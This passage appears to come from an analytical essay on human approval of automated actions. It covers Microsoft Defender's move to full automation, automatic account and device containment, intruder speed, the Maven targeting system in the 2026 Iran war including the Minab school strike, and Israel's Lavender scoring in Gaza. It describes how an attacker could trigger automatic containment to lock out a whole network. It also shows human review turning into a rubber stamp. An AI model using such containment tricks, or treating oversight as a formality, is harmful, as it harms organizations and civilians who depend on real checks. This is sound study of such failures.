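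From 16 August 2020, new customers started on full automation. In January 2021, a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that existing customers who had signed up for preview features would be moved to full automation on 16 February. Customers could switch back, and Microsoft did not change any settings they had made for particular groups of devices.

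Microsoft gave several reasons in the announcement. It had made its malware detection more accurate, improved the investigation system and added a way to undo remediations. It had also seen "thousands of cases" in which fully automated organizations contained a threat, while others stayed at high risk because of "lengthy pending time for approval of actions". The announcement doesn't include the length of those delays. Its only figure is that organizations on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower automation levels.

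According to Microsoft's documentation, organizations that joined before 16 August 2020 and never set up device groups kept the old default, which requires approval for all folders. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells managed security services, points out that at a small company, Defender may have spent years finding malware and proposing to remove it, with each proposal lapsing after a week. Everywan acknowledges that it makes money from this kind of worry, but its reasoning follows from Microsoft's documentation.

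On 1 July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that automated investigation would stop running as a separate feature in early September. Analysts would no longer be able to start investigations by hand, and any playbook that started one would stop working. Microsoft said its always-on antivirus software already performs the same detection and response, and told customers to run a full antivirus scan to check a machine. Everywan objects that a scan looks for bad files on one computer, whereas an investigation also followed a threat to other computers.

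This notice removes the button that starts an investigation in Defender, but doesn't mention the one for human approval of the result. When Everywan checked on 31 August, Microsoft's documentation still described the approval queue and its seven-day limit. Customers will lose some visibility, because investigations will no longer appear as a distinct type in their records. Microsoft acknowledges that this may affect monitoring and reporting.

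Approval can become a formality in Microsoft's email-security product. A Microsoft roadmap entry, last updated in February 2026, describes a feature that lets automated investigations "automatically approve all pending remediation actions" that they generate. Administrators have to turn it on, according to Handsontek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers.

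### What the 40% figure can support

Some gap between the two groups of customers was almost inevitable, because a removal that needs approval expires if the customer ignores it, leaving the malware in place. Suppose both groups met the same amount of malware and full automation removed all of it. Customers on lower automation levels would then have removed 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%. The other 29% would have stayed because an analyst refused, nobody answered in time, or the software never proposed a removal.

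But customers chose their own settings, so the two groups may not have faced the same amount of malware. Those on full automation may have been larger or attacked more often, and a company with more malware will remove more of it at any setting. Microsoft doesn't say whether it compared raw counts or shares, or whether it adjusted for size. "Lower levels of automation" could also include both customers who approved only removals from system folders and customers who had turned automated investigation off, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a person's approval.

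The figure also leaves out wrongful removals. If Defender quarantined a company's payroll program, that would not count against full automation. Counting only "high-confidence" samples probably keeps such errors rare, but a reader can't tell how rare. Microsoft could have reported how often customers undid a removal, which would give a minimum for the number of mistakes. The figure ignores timing too, so a file removed after six days counts the same as one removed in a minute.

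Microsoft's wording is also out of date. The 2021 announcement attributed the 40% to data from "the past year", and the documentation that Everywan read in August 2026 still did. Full automation very probably removes more malware than a queue that people neglect. How much more is unknown, and a trial that randomly assigned similar groups of computers to each setting would be a much better way to find out.

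### Why undo mattered

With an undo function, a person checks the action after it happens instead of before. In 2020 Microsoft added a bulk version, which let an analyst restore many quarantined files within seven days. Customers could also add a program to a list of allowed files so the software would not quarantine it again.

The approval queue also ran for seven days, so if a customer never looked at the console, the malware stayed under the old default and was removed under the new one, perhaps along with a few legitimate files. For most companies, losing those files does less harm than keeping the malware. An analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued the same way about user accounts: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst in the study thought automated responses were too risky. The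 two analysts may have had different accounts in mind, since a day without access matters much less for an office worker than for a hospital's only pharmacist.

Microsoft has since extended the same reasoning to a more disruptive action. Its *automatic attack disruption* feature contains compromised accounts and computers without human approval, and since May 2026 a preview version can isolate a computer from the network. The isolation eventually ends by itself, even if nobody notices that it was a mistake. Microsoft says it keeps the precision of these containment actions at 99% or higher, which means that at most one in a hundred is wrong.

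Undo works only if someone notices the mistake, understands what caused it and can still log in. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, describes how an attacker could turn automatic containment against the company it protects. Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder on several of them until Defender's confidence level was high enough to trigger a response. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's, and left the network's central account system inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

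Enriquez also described a real incident from the spring of 2025. A user typed a password into a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The company's analysts didn't realize their own software had done this, so they took it for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper, that customers should leave the feature on, and that they can exclude particular accounts and reverse any action. The test network was tiny and Enriquez was trying to break it, so the result shows that such a lockout can happen, but not how often. The obvious precaution is to exclude at least one administrator account from automatic containment, so that someone can still reverse the lockout. Microsoft's documentation generally advises against exclusions, which may discourage customers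 from taking this precaution.

### How fast intruders move

The usual argument against waiting for approval is that intruders are now too fast for it. CrowdStrike, a security company, tracks *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reported that data theft began within four minutes of entry in one intrusion.

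CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders, so it benefits when customers think intruders are fast. Its average also includes only intruders who broke out, because an attack stopped on the first computer has no breakout time. The typical intrusion may therefore allow more time to respond than the average suggests, but an approval step still has to work in the fast cases.

Measured response times are harder to find. Microsoft published one in 2026, for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, that Defender stopped with no approval step. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alerts: 102 seconds to correlate them and choose isolation, 14 to start the playbook and 12 to cut the computer off. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the intruder steal credentials. That's plausible, but it is a guess, and Microsoft sells Defender and chose to publish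 this success.

The 128 seconds also leave out D, the time before detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, although another part of the same account puts this at about 09:23:20. If the earlier times are right, the intruder may have had close to an hour before Defender raised an alert, which is longer than the average breakout time. Faster approval would have done little to shorten that time.

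If an alert came at the moment of entry and the software needed the same 128 seconds, an analyst would have about 27 minutes to receive a request and decide before an average intruder reached a second machine. LimaCharlie's ten-minute window is well within that limit. The default window in Kaspersky's security software is 60 minutes, according to the company's *Configuring manual approval of response actions*, and an approval near the end of it would come half an hour too late. Elastic's 24 hours and Defender's seven days are far longer. In the fastest case, the intruder would have reached a second machine more than a minute and a half before even the automatic isolation took effect.

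These windows are only upper limits, though. An analyst on duty might approve a request in thirty seconds, and Microsoft gave no measurements to support its complaint about long waits. A security team could measure its own waits by comparing request and response times in its logs, and it would learn more from that than from anyone's average breakout time.

### Which actions still wait for a person

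Government guidance from ASD's ACSC leaves each organization to choose which parts of a response to automate. It recommends that security professionals decide with help from the engineers who build the automation, developers who know what it might break and lawyers who know the regulations. It warns that badly configured software may mistake normal behavior for an attack and disrupt services, so it considers SOAR software usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team. But these organizations are also the least likely to have someone awake at night to approve a request, so neither automating responses nor waiting for approval suits them well.

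Vendors are more specific about when to require approval. Kaspersky recommends it for quarantining files, isolating computers and acting on user accounts, all of which can stop someone from working. Yet its software leaves manual approval off by default, so customers who want it must add it to each playbook. Microsoft required approval before an automated investigation could spread to ten or more additional devices, a rule based on how many machines a mistake would affect.

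In *AgentSOC* (2026), a design for AI-run security response, the software estimates how much each playbook would disrupt the business. It sends those with a high estimate to an analyst and runs the rest itself, starting with a dry run and keeping a way to undo the changes. If the estimate is wrongly low, a disruptive playbook runs without an analyst's review. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues for separating the classification of an alert from the approval and execution of a response, with approval and execution also kept separate, so that a confident classification isn't enough to authorize action.

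Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026 and found them divided. Most wanted language models to help sort alerts rather than take over, and wanted people to keep final responsibility for responding to incidents. The security chiefs in the study were more inclined to automate, because their organizations receive more alerts than people could read. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model on "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between logins. Volunteers interested in language models may not be typical of the profession, and people may overstate to a researcher how carefully they check a machine's work.

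Some teams plan to remove the approval step once they trust a playbook, as Elastic suggests. Splunk's *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* recommends that a playbook run its harmless steps first and then ask a person for approval, either permanently or while the team builds confidence in the automation. A few months without a rejection would be a poor reason to remove the step if nobody had been reading the requests.

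The decision may also pass from customers to vendors. According to Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for a company that sells automated security testing, AI components in leading computer security products are increasingly replacing rules set by customers. Even if a company's own playbook requires approval, a built-in feature may isolate a computer before an analyst approves it.

Practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study worried that they would come to rely too much on language models and miss real attacks. ASD's ACSC recommends regular exercises that imitate well-known attacks, to check that the software raises an alert and responds. These exercises would not reveal similar over-reliance among people who approve playbooks. The right answer in each exercise is to approve, so an analyst who approves everything would pass them all.

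## The Maven Smart System and US strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System is software that the US military uses to find targets, plan strikes on them and track the results. American forces relied on it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. As in a security operations center, software does much of the preparation and a person approves the action. But a commander can't undo a mistaken air strike the way an analyst can restore a wrongly quarantined file.

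The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts keep up with drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which specializes in combining data from many sources, became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, it reached about 80,000 a year later.

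### From a detection to a strike

Maven first combines data that was previously held in separate systems, such as drone video, satellite images, radar readings, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. CSIS describes the check as quick and straightforward, but gives no figures for how long it takes or how often analysts reject a label.

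Most of what outsiders know about the next steps comes from demonstrations. In the Pentagon's, a user picks a detected object as the target, and the software shows which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. A recommendation algorithm can rank these options. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through drones or other sensors. According to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), a Pentagon official said in one such demonstration that Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a workflow for attacking it.

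In the demonstration CSIS describes, the user goes from the yellow box to the order alone, but real strikes must be approved through a chain of command. *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, reports that the Pentagon said in 2024 that Maven helps with those approvals too. It adds that it is unclear exactly how American forces are using Maven in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when.

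Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. The Pentagon is replacing Claude because Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In 2023, Palantir published a demonstration of features it was still planning, in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action.

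| Step | Who performs it | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Software | Published accounts of the system in use |
| Labelling objects | Software | Published accounts of the system in use |
| Checking the labels | Person | CSIS's account; no figures on time or rejections |
| Picking a target on the screen | Person | Demonstrations only |
| Ranking weapons or aircraft | Software | Demonstrations; officials say Maven helped choose weapons in Iran |
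| Choosing an option and ordering the strike on the screen | Person | Demonstrations only; Cooper says that people make the final decisions |
| Assessing the damage | Person, with software that can process the reports | Demonstrations and Klare's account |

### The claimed gains in speed and staff

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that planning a strike used to involve eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. He said Maven, which Palantir supplies, does all of this in one system. His claim is about convenience and includes no measurement of time or accuracy.

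The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used about 20. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* applies the same numbers to the war in Iran, but the assessment covered only exercises. It is good evidence that a small team can process targets as fast as a very large one. The passage that CSIS quotes doesn't show whether the small team would notice as many bad targets, because it doesn't report what share of them were caught.

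Other claims are harder to assess. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven's image analysis, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had brought a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Cooper said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but didn't say which processes. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said that intelligence that once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now takes two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. But that intelligence warned crews about Iranian threats, so the time saved has little to do with approving targets.

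Maven mainly shortens two of the five stages of delay, detection (D) and preparation (P). Keeping everything in one system may also shorten N, because the proposal no longer has to move between programs to reach someone who can approve it. None of the claims includes a measurement of review time (R).

In military tests published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These results are probably out of date, since CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically. But as Maven's labels become more accurate, reviewers may miss a larger share of the remaining errors, because human inspectors tend to overlook errors that are rare.

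### A target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It's tempting to read this as the time that somebody had to review each target, but it is only the average gap between targets across the whole American force, where many teams worked in parallel. Suppose that targets arrive at a rate of λ per hour and each gets r hours of one person's attention. The number of reviewers who have to be at work at any moment is then

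n = λr

A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, so 42 reviewers could give each target an hour. The table applies the same formula to the slower pace later in the war.

| Targets per day | Average gap | Reviewers needed at any moment for one hour per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 42 |
| 500 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 21 |
| 300 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 12 to 13 |

Forty-two reviewers isn't many for the American military. Without knowing the number of reviewers (n), nobody can work out the review time per target (r) from the pace of the strikes. The 86-second figure would be close to the real review time only if every target had to pass one person working around the clock. A senior commander might be such a bottleneck, especially one who approved targets in batches, but the published accounts don't give the number of people who could approve a strike that day.

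Reviewers also didn't have to do all their work on the day of the attack. Officials had developed potential targets in Iran over several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. The pace of the first day doesn't show when a target was last reviewed carefully. An analyst might have spent a week on it in 2024, leaving the commander to confirm it at a glance in February 2026, or the last careful review might have been ten years earlier.

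After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Pigman reports. This is consistent with the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The slower pace alone might have given reviewers two or three times as long for each target, but American forces were also using up the targets they had prepared in peacetime. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list was mostly exhausted. Forces have to detect, prepare and review a new target during the war, perhaps within hours if it can move. Reviewers may therefore have had less time for each target in April than for those on the original list.

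Journalists have reported how long officers spent on individual targets in Gaza, but the published accounts of the Iran war describe review time only in general terms. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had "exceedingly small" windows to review the intelligence.

### The strike on the school at Minab

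At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Press reports that Human Rights Watch (2026) summarized in March found that Central Command officers had set the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence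 Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in July, describing press findings that at least one analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have turned from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without updating that database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept "revalidating" the school as a legitimate target.

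CNN reported a further failure in July. Three sources told the network that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The proposed targets went onto a strike list anyway, shortly before the war. Two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the opening attack (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

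The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, although the investigator reportedly submitted a first version in April. In March, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that the United States never targets civilians, and Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. President Trump conceded that month that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have been responsible, but he doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

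Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. If he is right, that would explain why planners wanted to strike the compound, but not why missiles hit a building that had been behind its own fence for about ten years.

The dispute extends to the damage assessment, the last step in Maven's cycle. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said this was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace that stage. CNN's sources said that Central Command had allowed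 only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran.

### Old data, ignored warnings and the part played by AI

Stale intelligence is the best-established cause, supported by the satellite images, the 2019 remark and officials' accounts. Preparing a target years ahead saves time when war comes, but the facts may change in the meantime. Even very rare changes add up over a long list and a long wait. If one military site in a thousand passed into civilian use each year, a hypothetical rate, about 1% of the list would be wrong after ten years without a proper check. That would be about ten sites in an opening attack on 1,000.

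Someone has to keep such a list current, as STRATCOM's planners do with the nuclear options. Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). The analyst's remark also shows that collecting the right information was not enough, since somebody in the intelligence services had spotted the school but the planners' database still listed a naval base.

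The account of ignored warnings comes from anonymous sources, and a defense official would tell CNN only that the investigation was continuing. If the sources are right, commanders overrode correct warnings built into the platform for developing targets, so they did not fail by trusting the software too much. But the warnings may have been too general to help much. If most of the records on Iran were years old, most of the targets would have had the same warning, and it would not have shown which building now held a school.

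The United States chose the date of this attack after weeks of planning, so the enemy did not impose the deadline, as it would on a president who has minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Commanders could also have delayed strikes on the fixed sites with the oldest records until someone had rechecked them, since a naval base can't move. A delay may mean losing the chance to hit a missile launcher, but waiting a few days to hit a building is usually a much smaller setback.

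AI's role in the school strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was human and unlikely to have resulted from new technology. The newspaper also reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list" without adequate supervision, but says it is unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in media reports that cite US officials. Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war when Pigman asked in April.

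These accounts may be compatible. If Maven took the site from the old database and ranked it highly, it did recommend the school, and the error still began with a record that people had failed to correct. Better image recognition would have made no difference, because a model can label a building correctly without identifying who uses it. It is harder to tell whether the strike would have happened without Maven, and nobody has published evidence that would settle this. The site had been on file for years, so it might have been struck anyway. But according to CSIS, 1,000 targets a day is ten times what was possible before the system existed, and a list a tenth as long might have left out a minor naval site.

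Less is known about the final approval than about any other step. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The accounts so far don't identify that person or establish how long they had to decide, whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence, or whether the senior officers who bypassed the warnings also approved the strike. An approver who saw only a current-looking record of a naval base had little chance of refusing, far less than one who saw a warning and a recent satellite image. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and what was feasible here depends largely on these details.

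### A formality, or more time for judgment

Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, worries that approving a target "could end up just being a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them. Tech Brew reports concerns that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Both are warnings about where the practice is heading, and neither includes measurements of how American officers review targets. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order.

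CSIS, by contrast, argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigor, because analysts spend less time hunting for data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 3% of their time on analysis and 97% on gathering the data. The Minab strike gives this argument some support, since a system that had connected the analyst's 2019 remark to the targeting database might have kept the school off the list.

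If Cukor's estimate is right and Maven reduced the time spent gathering data to zero, the same staff could do about 33 times as much analysis. If they also handled ten times as many targets, as CSIS's comparison for the first day of the war suggests, each target would still get more than three times as much analysis as before.

The Scarlet Dragon figures lead to a different answer. Three percent of the time of 2,000 people equals 60 people doing analysis full time. The new cell had only 20 people, so even if they did nothing else, each target would get a third of the analysis it got in 2003. The inputs are rough, since Cukor wasn't describing that cell and many of its 2,000 staff were probably not analysts. But the comparison shows that the usual arguments for Maven conflict, because an hour saved on gathering data can go into closer review, more targets or a smaller staff, but not all three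 at once.

Feldstein thinks American leaders have used the time saved to pursue more targets. He told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. According to Michigan Public (2026), Hegseth also cut by 90% the teams that help commanders confirm that targets are military and list places not to strike, including schools. Whatever the reason, the cut left fewer people to review targets and raise objections.

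In the Washington Institute's analysis, an Air Force officer welcomes the faster pace but argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts more weight on checking afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he warned O'Connor that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

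Publishing the Minab investigation would help show whether one strike was approved carefully, particularly if it included what the approver saw and for how long, but not whether the other 13,000 approvals were careful. To assess those, independent analysts could audit a random sample of the sites that American forces struck and estimate how many were not legitimate targets. This audit would count only the bad targets that reviewers approved. To estimate the share of bad targets that reviewers caught, analysts would also need the proposals that reviewers refused.

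The Army could run a more direct test in an exercise it already holds, such as Scarlet Dragon. The organizers could add a few former military sites to the target list, each with an old database entry and a recent image showing the change. One cell would use Maven and another the older tools, and the organizers would record how many planted sites each cell refused and how many valid targets it wrongly refused. If CSIS is right, the cell with Maven should catch more of the planted sites at the same pace. If Amaral's worry is justified, it should catch fewer, and the gap should widen as the organizers speed up the exercise.

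## Short reviews of machine-generated targets in Gaza

The Israeli military used software called Lavender during the war in Gaza to help find suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers who worked with it have described how long they spent on each name and what they checked. Published accounts of the Maven Smart System in Iran lack this detail. The Israeli military disputes much of what the officers said.

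The war began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israeli leaders wanted to strike more targets than the existing approval process could supply. The opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the army's chief of staff said 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

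### Lavender marks people, the Gospel marks buildings

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the Lavender software in April 2024, in an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said the software analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another militant group.

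In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls Lavender's method positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a small set of confirmed militants and leaves everyone else unlabeled. It looks for patterns that the confirmed cases share, then rates the rest of the population by similarity to them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, proposed a machine of this kind and listed features that might raise a person's rating, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

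Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. He said officers lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also brought up police officers and civil defense workers.

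The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures. The Israeli military announced in November 2023 that it used the system to produce targets "at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. The Gospel and Lavender can lead to the same house, because the Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person checks the Gospel's targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". He did not say how long the checks take, and the often-quoted 20 seconds refers to Lavender.

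### The review that the officers described

Before this war, Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank and find out where he lived and when he was home. Several people then discussed the target and a legal adviser signed off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target regardless of rank, and the list grew from dozens of names to tens of thousands.

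The officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the software's lists without checking why it had selected a person or looking at the raw intelligence.

For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the only remaining check was that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list probably meant the software had made a mistake. B. said he could tell quickly from the voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

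If "dozens" meant 60, these checks took B. 20 minutes a day. At five minutes per target, they would have taken five hours, which is long but fits into a shift. He presumably had other duties, and he described superiors shouting for more targets. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the army kept the checks short because it trusted the software and wanted more targets, and that reviewers could have spent longer on each target if it had asked them to.

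The officers then had to locate the man and estimate the harm to others. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when he entered his family's home. Software estimated how many people were in the house by reducing its prewar number of residents by the share of the neighborhood that had left, so a house with ten residents counted as five if half the neighborhood had fled. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit, which two sources put at 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. None of these steps rechecked whether the man was a militant.

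The facts could also change after the approval. One officer told Abraham about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Even an excellent review at 8 p.m. could not have prevented this without another check just before the strike.

### The Israeli military's account

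The military's fullest reply is a statement to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

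The military describes a much more demanding review than a check of the target's sex. Analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the military's own directives. Someone must also assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of every strike. The military insists that these assessments are individual, which contradicts the officers' account of a fixed number of permitted deaths for each junior militant. It says that commanders judge whether the harm would be excessive from the information they have before a strike, and that it doesn't carry out strikes they judge excessive.

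The statement also says that officers review targets before a strike and choose a weapon to suit the building, its surroundings and the people nearby. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools, which Abraham's sources partly accepted. It rejects outright the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reports that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also publicly defended the use of Lavender that April.

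The army's statement and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, since much of the statement describes rules and the officers were describing practice. The directives may have required an independent examination that officers under pressure skipped, or the army may have counted the check of the target's sex as the examination. In the statement, the army doesn't say how long analysts take, which records they open or how many names they reject.

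The dispute over what the software does is easier to assess. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham, who obtained footage and slides. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions. He was discussing a target machine first used in 2021, and Abraham presents the lecture as evidence of systems like Lavender. The system he described is far closer to the scoring system the officers described than to a simple database.

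### What a check can catch

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong, which makes 100 errors. A reviewer applies a check that can detect only a fifth of those errors. If N is the number of proposals, b the share that are bad and c the catch rate, then

wrong approvals = Nb(1 − c) = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80

The reviewer catches 20 errors and approves the other 80. If the reviewer rejects no valid targets, 80 of the 980 approvals (8.2%) are wrong, only slightly below the 10% that would be wrong without review.

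More time may not help. Let s be the share of errors that involve the attribute being tested, and d the chance that the reviewer notices such an error. If the check can't reveal any other kind of error, then

c = sd

A slower, more careful reviewer can raise d to at most 1, so c never exceeds s. If a fifth of the errors are women, a reviewer who checks only the target's sex will approve at least 80 wrong targets, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. The table adds a hypothetical second check, on whether the person using the phone is the suspect, and assumes that in another three-fifths of the errors someone else is using it.

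| Check | Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Sex, with half of the women missed | 10% | 90 |
| Sex, done perfectly | 20% | 80 |
| Sex and phone user, both done perfectly | 80% | 20 |

The figure of one fifth is invented, and the real share may have been lower. B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had passed on to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice would catch the mistake if the militant had given the phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to another man. It would also miss the mistake if Lavender had flagged a man with the same name as a militant, a male relative with similar calling patterns or a male civil defense worker.

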